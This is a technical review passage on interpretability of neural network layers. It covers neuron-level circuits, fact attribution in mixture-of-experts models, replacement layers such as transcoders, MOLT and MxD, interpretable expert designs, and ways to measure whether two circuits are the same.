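For each task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others. The test used the original model with nothing frozen. They left the selected neurons alone, set all the others to their average activation, and computed

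faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the value of m with every neuron set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the selected neurons are enough to restore the model's full preference. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest, in which case the ideal value is 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feedforward neurons, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, came close to the ideal on both measures. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and they required no autoencoder training. Freezing only helped to pick the neurons, and the final test runs on the unfrozen model, so these results do not depend on the frozen version being a good description of it.

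The choice of unit brought an even larger gain. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those made of the coordinates of the layer's output, after W_down. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while W_down mixes the neurons together. They found the same advantage in two Gemma 2 models.

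The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the top thousand neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. In a harder case, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, and changing the activations of any group but one changed the model's top answer. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

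None of the models they tested had experts, so the method is untested on mixture-of-experts layers. They mention these layers only in their discussion, as an architecture that enforces sparsity and could therefore suit the method. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports cleaner neuron-level representations in experts, which is some reason for optimism. But the two sentences of a pair may go to different experts, and then some neurons would run on only one of the sentences. An analyst would also have to decide whether to freeze the gating weights. If they are frozen, a neuron that affects the answer by changing the router's selection gets no credit for that effect. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, preliminary work by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, proposes training a replacement layer, which would avoid freezing the activations.

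### Attributing facts to shared and routed experts

Li and colleagues did study models with experts, and they avoided the problem of nonlinearity by treating each expert's output as a fixed vector. Their importance score for an expert is

I = log p(word | u + g v) − log p(word | u)

where u is the residual stream just before the layer, v is the expert's output, g is its gating weight, and "word" is the correct answer. The same formula applies to single neurons. The probabilities come from applying the model's final matrix directly to the stream, so the score measures how far the expert pushes the prediction towards the answer by itself. It misses whatever later layers do with v.

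They compared Qwen 1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral-8x7B with three dense models on 12 kinds of knowledge, such as countries' capitals and people's birthplaces. One measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. They also switched off different combinations of experts in Qwen 1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert in every layer and selects four of 60 routed ones.

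| Experts left on | Correct answer in the top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 3% | 0.01 |
| Highest-ranked routed expert only | 0% | 0 |
| Shared and second-ranked | 4% | 0.01 |
| Shared and highest-ranked | 82% | 0.59 |
| Shared and all four routed | 85% | 0.63 |

Li and colleagues conclude that shared experts do general groundwork, such as recognising an entity, and routed experts refine it into a specific answer. The table shows that the model needs both the shared expert and the top routed one, but not that they divide the work in this way. About 75 of the 100 most important neurons were in shared experts. An even split would have been 50, since on any one token the shared expert has 5,632 neurons and the four routed experts have 5,632 in total.

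The researchers also blocked the ten routed experts that mattered most often for each kind of knowledge. The table gives the MRR before and after.

| Knowledge | Qwen 1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country's language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Person's birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
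| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |

The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but on capitals its MRR fell *to* 0.76, a 24% drop that is smaller than Qwen's 44%. OLMoE lost more than Qwen on the other three. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's robustness to its greater depth and shared experts, but Mixtral has no shared expert and lost the least on three of the four. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of a shared expert.

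Their claim that mixture-of-experts models are 37% more efficient per layer is also weak. It rests on a comparison of Qwen 1.5-MoE with a dense Qwen model that has a third more layers, and the figures in the text differ from those in the table. Mixtral and the dense Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers, score almost the same (0.212 and 0.211).

The importance score takes the gating weights as given, so it cannot detect a component that affects the answer by changing those weights. Li and colleagues found such a component by suppressing a single attention head in layer 19 of Qwen 1.5-MoE, which lowered the average gating probability of the top four experts by 54% and the MRR by 29%. Forcing the router to use one expert in layer 20 brought the MRR back to 85% of its original value. If the 29% and 85% figures have the same baseline, that expert restored about half of the lost MRR, and the rest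 of the head's effect must have reached the answer in some other way.

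## Training layers whose experts are easier to read

Freezing the activations of an ordinary expert gives an exact matrix, but that matrix is seldom small. A researcher who wants smaller circuits can train a replacement layer for the existing model or, as Schug did with sgatlin, train a new model whose layers are easier to read. A replacement layer leaves the original model unchanged but only approximates the layer it replaces. A new model needs no approximation, but it requires training from scratch and may perform worse than a model of the usual design.

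### Transcoders

The usual replacement is a transcoder, a feedforward layer that is much wider than the original but has only a few active units on any one token. It computes

f(x) = Σ_h z_h d_h, where z = S(W_enc x)

The function S sets all but a few entries of z to zero, and d_h is the output vector of unit h. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict the original layer's output from its input. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with 24,576 units for GPT-2, whose feedforward layers have 3,072 neurons each.

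A transcoder also has an effective circuit, which for ReLU units without biases is the sum of d_h e_h^T over the active units, where e_h is row h of W_enc. With 32 active units, the circuit's rank is at most 32. But the original layer's output is not confined to 32 directions, so the transcoder has to leave out part of it.

Lindsey and colleagues object that transcoders also "shatter" a computation into many small pieces. In earlier work, they found that transcoders represented addition with units for individual sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations can do the arithmetic. Separate units for each sum give the right answers but miss that structure. Representing computation this way is also inefficient, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that a transcoder large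 enough to capture all of a model's computation would need many more parameters than the model itself.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Their alternative is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, which replaces the feedforward layer with

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each transform t has a gate and a matrix. The gate compares the token with the vector e_t, subtracts a threshold b_t and applies an activation function φ, which leaves most transforms off for any given token. The matrix U_t V_t has limited rank because it is the product of a tall matrix and a wide one. Apart from its gate, each transform is linear in the token, so once the gates are recorded, the effective circuit is the same kind of weighted sum as in a layer with linear experts.

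The gates and the matrices train together. The training objective rewards a close match to the original layer's output and adds a penalty proportional to each gate's value times the Frobenius norm of its matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Without the norm, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking a gate and enlarging its matrix by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged.

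For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a mixture of transforms of different ranks gave the best results, doing better than transforms of a single rank with the same total number of parameters. For every transform of rank 512, the mixture had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each rank accounted for about the same number of parameters.

Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of this model. With the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders' error seemed to level off as they grew, though the researchers say that poor tuning may have caused this. Matching the number of active units also favours MOLTs, because an active transcoder unit is a rank-one matrix, while the average transform in a MOLT has a rank of about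 83. An analyst therefore has much more to interpret in a MOLT than in a transcoder with the same number of active units.

A second test compared how these layers and the original layer respond to small changes in the input. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between each layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, and the Jacobian of the original layer. MOLTs matched the original substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and transcoders matched it less well as they grew. These results come from a different, 18-layer model because the researchers had not yet run the test on Haiku.

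The researchers could see fairly easily when a transform was active. One high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It was harder to establish what the transforms did to the token. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and looked for pairs of features that a transform connected strongly, but they found the pairs difficult to interpret. They had more success with attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another on a single prompt. In one graph, a "France" feature contributed to a "Paris" feature through a transform that was also active for France. The researchers count this among the less informative cases, because the transform seems to repeat what the "France" feature already shows. Many other connections ran through transforms for common words like "is". The researchers describe the whole method as preliminary.

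### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues took a similar approach independently, but their experts have full rank. Their Mixture of Decoders, or MxD, computes

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_n z, where a = top-K(G x) and z = φ(W_enc x)

Here G is the router's matrix, a is the vector of gating weights, and z is a hidden layer as wide as the original one. Every entry of z can be active. The experts W_n are therefore linear in the hidden units but not in the token, so an analyst who wants a single matrix from token to output still has to freeze the activation function.

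Tens of thousands of separate full-rank matrices would take up far too much memory. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the study, 86,000 of them would need 2.16 trillion parameters in one layer. MxD avoids this by deriving all experts from one shared matrix:

W_n = diag(c_n) W_dec

Expert n has only one number of its own for each output coordinate, which rescales the corresponding row of W_dec. If none of these numbers is zero, W_n has the same rank as W_dec. In the trained layers, the measured rank averaged 99% of the maximum in all four models.

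The shared matrix also simplifies the layer's output to

MxD(x) = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊙ (W_dec z)

Suppose W_dec z is (2, −1) and two experts are active, with c_1 = (1, 0.5), c_2 = (0, 3) and gating weights 0.5 and 0.2. The combined scaling vector is (0.5, 0.85), so the output is (1, −0.85). Experts can strengthen, weaken or reverse each coordinate of a common output, but they all depend on the same dense hidden layer. Full rank therefore does not mean that they can compute very different things.

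Oldfield and colleagues trained the router, encoder and decoders together to minimize the squared difference from the original layer's output, divided by the length of that output. They needed no sparsity penalty because the top-K function fixes the number of active experts. They tested the method on models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. With few active units, MxD's error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders with the same number of parameters. When substituted into the models, MxD also raised the next-token loss less than transcoders did at every level of sparsity. It also did better than skip transcoders, which add an unrestricted linear map from input to output.

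MxD is this accurate partly because it keeps the form of the original hidden layer, including the dense neurons that made the original hard to interpret. For the Llama model, an MxD with the same type of gated hidden layer as the original had just over a tenth of the error of versions with a plain ReLU or GeLU layer. MxD's experts are about as good as transcoder units at indicating, for instance, the topic of a news article, but slightly worse on average at picking out properties of individual names. Among the first nine experts in two models, some responded to online role-playing games, abbreviations, months or punctuation.

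They also compared their layer with low-rank experts. These reproduced the original layer less accurately as their rank fell, but still far more accurately than transcoders did. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank makes each transform's role narrower and easier to interpret, but they had not tested this against MxD. The better choice may depend on whether the analyst needs an accurate copy of the layer or small pieces to study.

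Both kinds of replacement require substantial resources. One replacement layer for the 3-billion-parameter model has 604 million parameters, eight times as many as the original layer, and took about two days to train on one A100 GPU.

### What reconstruction error means for a claim about the model

The original layer's output equals the replacement's output plus an error, and an explanation of the replacement does not cover that error. Even if the error is small on average, the explanation can therefore be wrong about a particular behaviour. For example, if the original output is (3, 0.1) and the replacement gives (3, 0), the squared error is only about 0.1% of the squared length of the original output. But if a later attention head reads only the second coordinate, the replacement has dropped everything that head uses.

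Putting the replacement into the model and measuring the next-token loss is a better test, because errors then count according to their effect on the prediction. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), inserting a sparse autoencoder into a small GPT-2 model raised its perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6. Oldfield and colleagues also compared whole continuations. Given the opening words of a news item about the governor of Virginia, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model continued with his decision not to seek re-election. The model with an MxD layer gave the same continuation, but the model with a transcoder wrote about a challenge from other Democrats. Because the loss is an average over ordinary text, it can still hide errors in rare behaviour.

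Even a perfect match would not prove that the two layers work in the same way, since a list of sums and a geometric procedure can give identical answers to addition problems. Comparing Jacobians helps because two layers that agree on an input may respond differently when it changes, but the comparison only covers very small changes. A circuit in a replacement layer is best treated as a hypothesis about the original model that experiments on the original can test.

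### Sparse experts from the start: MoE-X and Monet

The alternative is to train the whole model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues first looked for what makes neurons interpretable, using small transformers trained on the written moves of chess games. Chess is convenient because the board position is known at every move. For each property of the board, such as whether a knight stands on a certain square, they found the neuron that predicted it best. The model's coverage is the average F1 score of these neurons. F1 combines the share of a neuron's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and its maximum is 1.

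Coverage was higher in wider hidden layers and, in most cases, in layers with fewer active neurons. A model with a hidden layer 16 times as wide as its residual stream reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a narrower model and sparse autoencoder with about the same total number of parameters.

A mixture-of-experts layer is already wide and sparse. Placing the hidden neurons of all experts side by side and multiplying each expert's neurons by its gating weight gives one large feedforward layer in which most neurons are zero. Within a selected expert, however, nearly all neurons are normally active. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X reduces this number by using ReLU in the experts and routing each token to experts that will have few active neurons.

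On average, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were active with GeLU, compared with about 166 with ReLU. Having fewer active neurons also matters for circuit analysis, because it lowers the limit on the rank of the frozen matrix to about 166, not far above the 128 of Schug's layer.

The router has to estimate how many neurons an expert would activate without running it. Yang and colleagues treat the weights that connect input coordinate i to the neurons of an expert as random draws from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The value of a neuron before the ReLU is then also normally distributed, with

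mean μ_h = Σ_i μ_i x_i and variance σ_h² = Σ_i σ_i² x_i²

The probability that a neuron is active is Φ(μ_h/σ_h), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of 0.5 predicts about 1,416, so the router ranks the expert with the lower ratio first. The router computes its scores from the experts' own weights and has no separate matrix to learn. Training the router therefore also changes the experts and pushes them towards sparser activity. The estimates closely tracked the measured sparsity, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

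Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with other designs with the same number of active parameters. Reconstruction measures how well the board position can be recovered from the neurons. "Switch" is a standard mixture-of-experts layer that also has eight experts, two of them active.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
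| Dense, GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet-HD | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet-VD | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |

Most of the improvement in coverage comes from using experts at all, since MoE-X scores only 0.004 higher than Switch. MoE-X has a larger advantage in reconstruction, and nearly all of it comes from ReLU. ReLU experts with an ordinary router reached 0.829, while GeLU experts with the new router reached only 0.740. But ReLU lowered both scores in a dense model, so sparse activity does not always make neurons more interpretable.

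Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, has many small experts, each intended to be monosemantic. In this test, both of its variants had a slightly lower loss than the dense GeLU model, but their neurons scored worse on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the product keys Monet uses to select experts, because experts that share a row or column cannot have independent scores. PEER, which also uses product keys, did poorly too. But both designs also differ from Switch in the size and number of their experts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of product keys, and EleutherAI found weak evidence of the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues were also comparing Monet with their own design, and they used a small chess model. The result is still relevant to sgatlin, whose router also uses product keys.

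For ordinary language, Yang and colleagues trained small and medium versions of MoE-X, with 180 and 555 million active parameters. The small one had a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, worse than Switch's 18.4. At medium size, MoE-X was better than Switch on two of four test sets and slightly worse on the other two. MoE-X and Switch both did better than GPT-2 models trained on the same data, but the GPT-2 models had only 124 and 354 million parameters. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each neuron from text that activated it, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate the neuron. The small MoE-X matched GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder on this test, and the medium one did better.

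### Experts with private output coordinates

MoE-X makes the neurons inside the experts sparser, but the experts still add their outputs together in the same coordinates of the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, gave each expert its own coordinates to write to. Every selected expert reads the whole token, and its output is

y_(S_e) = g_e u_e(x)

where S_e is the set of coordinates that belong to expert e, and u_e is a small SwiGLU network. The coordinates of unselected experts receive zero from the layer.

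To test the effect, Mankash and colleagues built a task in which the hidden cause of every example is known. Each of the 32 causes makes one set of bits likely to be on in a 256-bit observation and another set likely to be on in a 128-bit target. The model has to predict the target from the observation, which it can only do by working out the cause. It never receives the cause as a label. They trained a dense model, a standard mixture of experts and a Mixture of Wide Experts, or MoWE. The last two had 32 experts per layer and ran four of them on each example. In MoWE, each expert had four of the 128 coordinates to itself.

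All three models predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly. In both models with experts, the router had learned to separate the causes. Knowing which experts ran gave 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard model and 3.01 in MoWE, compared with the 3.47 nats needed to identify one of 32 equally likely causes. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

The outputs differed much more than the routing. In MoWE, single coordinates and groups of four were each associated with fewer causes than in the other models. Setting one group to zero also harmed predictions for a narrower range of causes than it did in the standard model. An analyst who looked only at the routers would have found the two models equally well organized and missed that the standard model mixed the causes again when it added up the experts' outputs.

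Mankash and colleagues also report the average overlap between the outputs of different experts, which was 0.0096 in the standard model and zero by construction in MoWE. The standard model's figure looks negligible only because it is averaged over all pairs of 32 experts. The total overlap was about 31% of the summed squared lengths of the experts' outputs.

The researchers then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. In MoWE, the residual stream had 768 coordinates, and each layer had 768 experts with eight neurons and one output coordinate each. The router selected 38 experts per token, so the layer's effective circuit has at most 38 nonzero rows, each from a single expert. Its rank is therefore at most 38, while a standard layer with the same number of active neurons could have a rank of up to 304. The experts' outputs are separate only within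 a layer, because attention and the experts in other layers write to the same coordinates.

| | Dense | Standard experts | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 363.7 million | 274.2 million |
| Multiplications per token | 133.2 million | 137.8 million | 133.4 million |
| Next-token loss | 2.452 | 2.220 | 2.417 |
| Specificity of coordinates | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after random rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

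MoWE did slightly better than the dense model but much worse than the model with standard experts. The losses correspond to a perplexity of about 11.2 for MoWE, 22% higher than the 9.2 for standard experts. Some of this gap may arise because the standard model has more parameters and because each MoWE layer can change only 38 of the 768 coordinates for a given token. MoWE reached 97.7% of the dense model's throughput.

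Specificity measures how well a description fits one coordinate in particular. A language model described each coordinate from passages that activated it strongly and then rated how well the description fitted new passages for the same coordinate. The researchers corrected this rating, r, with the rating q that a description borrowed from another coordinate received:

specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q)

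The correction makes a large difference. Before it, the standard model rated higher than MoWE (0.630 against 0.601), but borrowed descriptions fitted the standard model's coordinates almost as well, scoring 0.495 compared with 0.162 for MoWE. MoWE's coordinates were about as specific as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489. When the researchers rotated the coordinate system at random, most of MoWE's advantage disappeared, so the advantage depends on these particular coordinates.

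Sparsity may have contributed to the result along with private coordinates. Each MoWE coordinate is zero for about 95% of tokens, while those of the other two models are almost never exactly zero. A coordinate that is rarely active may be easier to describe whether or not it has a private expert. The comparison also used only one trained model of each type and one language model as judge.

Mankash and colleagues tested the coordinates on the prompt "A right angle is 90", which the model completed with "degrees". They found four coordinates, in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, whose descriptions concerned numbers and measurements. Setting all four to zero lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79, far more than zeroing random sets of four from the same layers. But the probability of "degrees" fell only from 0.715 to 0.670, so the prediction did not depend on this path alone. When the researchers added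 the values of seven coordinates from this prompt to the model's activity on "A rectangle has four", the top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 random sets of coordinates had that effect. However, the researchers chose the prompts and the strength of the change while developing the example.

### Whether the form of the router matters

Changing the router is less drastic than changing what the experts compute or where they write. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, replaced the standard router's dot product with the cosine similarity:

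r_i = τ (x · a_i)/(|x| |a_i|)

The vector a_i, called a semantic anchor, represents the kind of token that the expert should receive. The learned number τ determines how much more weight the router gives to the best matches.

They compared the two routers in small models with four layers and 256 experts per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. Everything else was the same, including a penalty on experts whose share of the tokens was too small or too large. Training began with one expert per token and later switched to four. Over three runs, the cosine router had an average perplexity of 12.57 and the linear router 12.45. When training began with two experts per token instead of one, the cosine router had the lower perplexity, at 12.52 compared with 12.57.

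Experts specialized to almost the same degree with cosine and linear routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak took the 20 tokens most typical of each expert and used a separate language model to measure how similar the tokens were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.362 with cosine routing and 0.361 with linear routing. Three large language models also rated the coherence of every expert that received any tokens, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average ratings for the two routers differed by at most 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Starting training with two experts instead of one lowered the similarity score to about 0.33 with either router. The training schedule thus had a larger effect than the type of router, though still a modest one.

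Some smaller differences favoured cosine routing. Each expert received a somewhat narrower vocabulary, and the router's decisions were more uniform from layer to layer. A cosine router needs about three times as much computation as a linear router, but this is a small part of the whole model's computation.

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the advantage of cosine routing is direct inspection, because each score is a similarity between a token and an anchor. A linear router's scores are almost as easy to inspect, since each one also comes from comparing the token with an expert's fixed vector. Cosine routing removes the effect of the two vectors' lengths, but the normalization before the layer already keeps the token's length roughly constant. With either router, an analyst can see how well a token matches an expert's vector, but still has to find out which properties of the token produced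 the match.

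## What gating weights say about a circuit's identity

To tell whether a layer processed two tokens in the same way, an analyst needs a rule for deciding when two circuits are the same. Schug compares their gating weights and leaves the matrices aside. He writes that each circuit is "uniquely identified by the sparse gating weights that created it", and he measures how far apart two circuits are by the cosine distance between their gating weights:

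circuit distance = 1 − (g · g')/(|g| |g'|)

This is 0 when g and g' are proportional and 1 when they have no active neuron in common. It takes little computation because only a few entries of g and g' are nonzero. But it ignores the neurons' input and output vectors, so it directly measures only how much two of the router's decisions differ. Whether the circuits differ to the same extent depends on the neurons.

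### Can different gating weights give the same circuit?

Because the neurons' vectors are fixed, two tokens with the same gating weights receive the same matrix. The gating weights identify the circuit only if different gating weights also give different matrices. Schug does not prove this, and it does not follow from the design of the layer.

The converse is a question about linear equations, because the effective circuit M is a weighted sum of rank-one matrices. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, give the identity that turns such a sum into an ordinary matrix equation:

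vec(M) = B g

Here vec(M) is M with its columns stacked into one long vector, and column i of B is neuron i's rank-one matrix stacked the same way. Two gating vectors g and g' give the same circuit exactly when B(g − g') = 0. If the neurons' matrices are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, different gating vectors always give different circuits.

A matrix for a stream of width d has d² entries, so at most d² neurons can be independent. Schug's layers stay well below this limit. The largest published setting has 200,704 neurons per layer against a limit of 1,048,576, and the smallest has 25,600 against 65,536.

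Staying below the limit makes independence possible but does not guarantee it. If the weights were random draws from a continuous distribution, the neurons would be independent with probability 1. They could be dependent only if certain determinants, which are polynomials in the weights, were all zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere. At one such point, each neuron reads one coordinate and writes to one coordinate, with a different pair for every neuron. Each neuron's rank-one matrix then has a single 1 in a different place, so the matrices are independent. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a similar argument for a more general result.

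The claim holds if every set of 256 neurons is independent, even if the full set is not, because the router selects only 128 neurons per token and two circuits therefore involve at most 256. Sidiropoulos and colleagues define the Kruskal rank of a matrix as the largest number k such that any k of its columns are independent, so a Kruskal rank of at least 256 for B is enough. With random weights, B would meet this condition even in a layer with more than d² neurons, because the argument about determinants applies to each set of 256 separately.

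But trained weights are not random draws, and training may give two neurons nearly the same input and output vectors. Their matrices would still be independent in the strict sense, but circuits that used one or the other would look almost identical to an analyst. Schug does not report how similar the neurons in his trained models are. *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies that found considerable redundancy among trained experts. Those experts were whole feedforward networks, so the finding is only a reason to check for redundancy among single neurons.

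### The distance between two matrices

A direct way to compare two circuits is to subtract one matrix from the other and take the Frobenius norm of the difference. Schug does not use this distance, but his equations lead to a simple formula for it.

The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For the rank-one matrices of neurons i and j, this sum splits into two dot products:

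K_ij = (w_out,i · w_out,j)(w_in,i · w_in,j)

K_ij is the overlap of neurons i and j. It is large only if they read from similar directions and write to similar directions. If they read from the same direction but write to perpendicular ones, their overlap is zero. A neuron's overlap with itself, K_ii, is the squared size of its matrix.

Let Δg = g − g'. The difference between the circuits is Σ_i Δg_i w_out,i w_in,i^T, and taking the inner product of this matrix with itself gives

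|M − M'|² = Σ_i Σ_j Δg_i Δg_j (w_out,i · w_out,j)(w_in,i · w_in,j)

The analyst can compute the overlaps without writing out either matrix. At most 256 neurons are involved, so there are at most 32,896 distinct overlaps. The same overlaps give the cosine distance between the matrices, 1 − ⟨M, M'⟩/(|M| |M'|), where ⟨M, M'⟩ = Σ_i Σ_j g_i g'_j K_ij. This distance has the same scale as circuit distance, so the two are easy to compare.

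Circuit distance and the matrix comparison are equal when all neurons have matrices of the same size and different neurons have no overlap. Both conditions nearly hold before training. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/32 in absolute value, so the overlap of two random neurons is about a thousandth of a neuron's overlap with itself. Schug's code also draws the initial weights of all neurons from the same distribution, so their matrices are similar in size. Circuit distance is therefore a good substitute for the matrix comparison in an untrained layer, but nothing in the training objective ensures that it remains one.

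### Where circuit distance goes wrong

Overlap between neurons can make circuit distance too large. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the same input vector and the same output vector, and the router selects neuron 1 for one token and neuron 2 for another. The gating weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the circuit distance is 1, the value for two circuits with nothing in common. But the two matrices are identical. In the formula, Δg is (1, −1) and all four overlaps equal K, so the squared distance between the matrices is K − K − K + K = 0.

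Near-duplicates have almost the same effect. If the two input vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and so do the two output vectors, the matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.95², or about 0.90. The circuit distance is still 1, while the matrix cosine distance is about 0.10.

Circuit distance can be too small when the neurons' matrices differ in size. For example, two circuits might have gating weights (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0.2) on three neurons with no overlap. The dot product of the weights is 1 and each has a squared length of 1.04, so the circuit distance is 1 − 1/1.04, or about 0.04. If the three neurons' matrices all have size 1, this is also the matrix cosine distance. If the second neuron's matrix instead has size 10, its contribution to the first circuit has size 2, twice that of the shared neuron. The squared sizes of the two circuits are then 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 0.04 = 1.04,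 while their inner product is still 1. The matrix cosine distance is now 1 − 1/√5.2, or about 0.56.

These neurons are hypothetical, and it is unknown how often trained layers contain similar ones. But the scale of gating weights is partly arbitrary in any layer of Schug's design with more than one channel. Multiplying all of a channel's keys by 3 and dividing all its output vectors by 3 triples the channel's gating weights, but the router selects the same neurons and the layer's output does not change. Suppose two tokens activate different neurons in one channel and the same neuron in another, with gating weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the last entry belongs to the second channel. Their circuit distance is 0.5. Rescaling the second channel in this way changes the gating weights to (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) and the distance to 0.1. Two models that compute the same function can therefore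 have different circuit distances for the same pair of tokens. The matrix distance does not change, because the factors of 3 cancel.

Cosine distance also ignores the overall size of the gating weights. Doubling all of them doubles the matrix, but the circuit distance between the two versions is 0. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) deliberately count two networks as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other. But for a layer inside a transformer, the size can matter, because an output twice as large has more influence on the residual stream.

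Schug says that the circuits form a metric space, which is not strictly true for cosine distance. In a metric space, going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but 1 from the first to the third. The angle between vectors does satisfy the rule, and it ranks a circuit's neighbours in the same order as cosine distance does. A search for nearest neighbours therefore gives the same result with either measure, unless it uses a shortcut that relies on the rule.

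### Four questions and four measures

"The same circuit" can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. Two tokens may have the same selected neurons, the same gating weights, the same matrix, or matrices with the same effect on the tokens that occur in practice. Each meaning needs its own measure.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons did the router select? | Number of neurons selected for both tokens, divided by the number selected for either | Gating weights and neurons' vectors |
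| With what gating weights? | Circuit distance | Size and overlap of the neurons' matrices |
| What matrix results? | Distance between the matrices | Which inputs are common |
| What does the matrix do to tokens? | Average difference in output on a chosen set of tokens | Behaviour on other tokens |

The circuits with gating weights (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0.2) can look similar or different depending on what is compared. They share one of three neurons, so their selections are mostly different. Their gating weights are almost identical, but their matrices are far apart if the second neuron is large. Even then, if no token has a component in the second neuron's input direction, that neuron never contributes anything, and the two circuits may have almost the same effect in practice.

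The average squared difference in output has a formula much like that for the matrices:

average |Mz − M'z|² = Σ_i Σ_j Δg_i Δg_j (w_out,i · w_out,j)(w_in,i^T C w_in,j)

where C is the average of z z^T over the chosen tokens. C records which directions are common among the tokens and which of them occur together. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the squared matrix distance. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove a more general version of this relation for networks whose layers compute polynomials. If the inputs are standard normal, the average agreement between two such networks' outputs equals an inner product of their weights. The distance between matrices is thus also a distance between outputs, but for inputs that vary equally in all directions, which tokens in a language model need not do.

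Averaging over real tokens has its own drawback, because two circuits may agree on every token in an analyst's sample and still differ on a rare kind of text. An experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues illustrates a similar problem in an image classifier. They trained the classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training it to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Measures based on outputs missed the change when computed only on images without the diamond, but the measure based on weights detected it and showed that it affected the label 9.

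Choosing tokens on which to compare two circuits is also difficult in principle. The model applies a circuit only to tokens that produce exactly that circuit's gating weights, and the sample may contain just one such token. A comparison requires applying both circuits to the same inputs, so at least one circuit must be applied to a token that the router would have given a different circuit. The two tokens that produced the circuits, or the tokens with the most similar gating weights, are reasonable choices because they stay close to the circuits' normal use.

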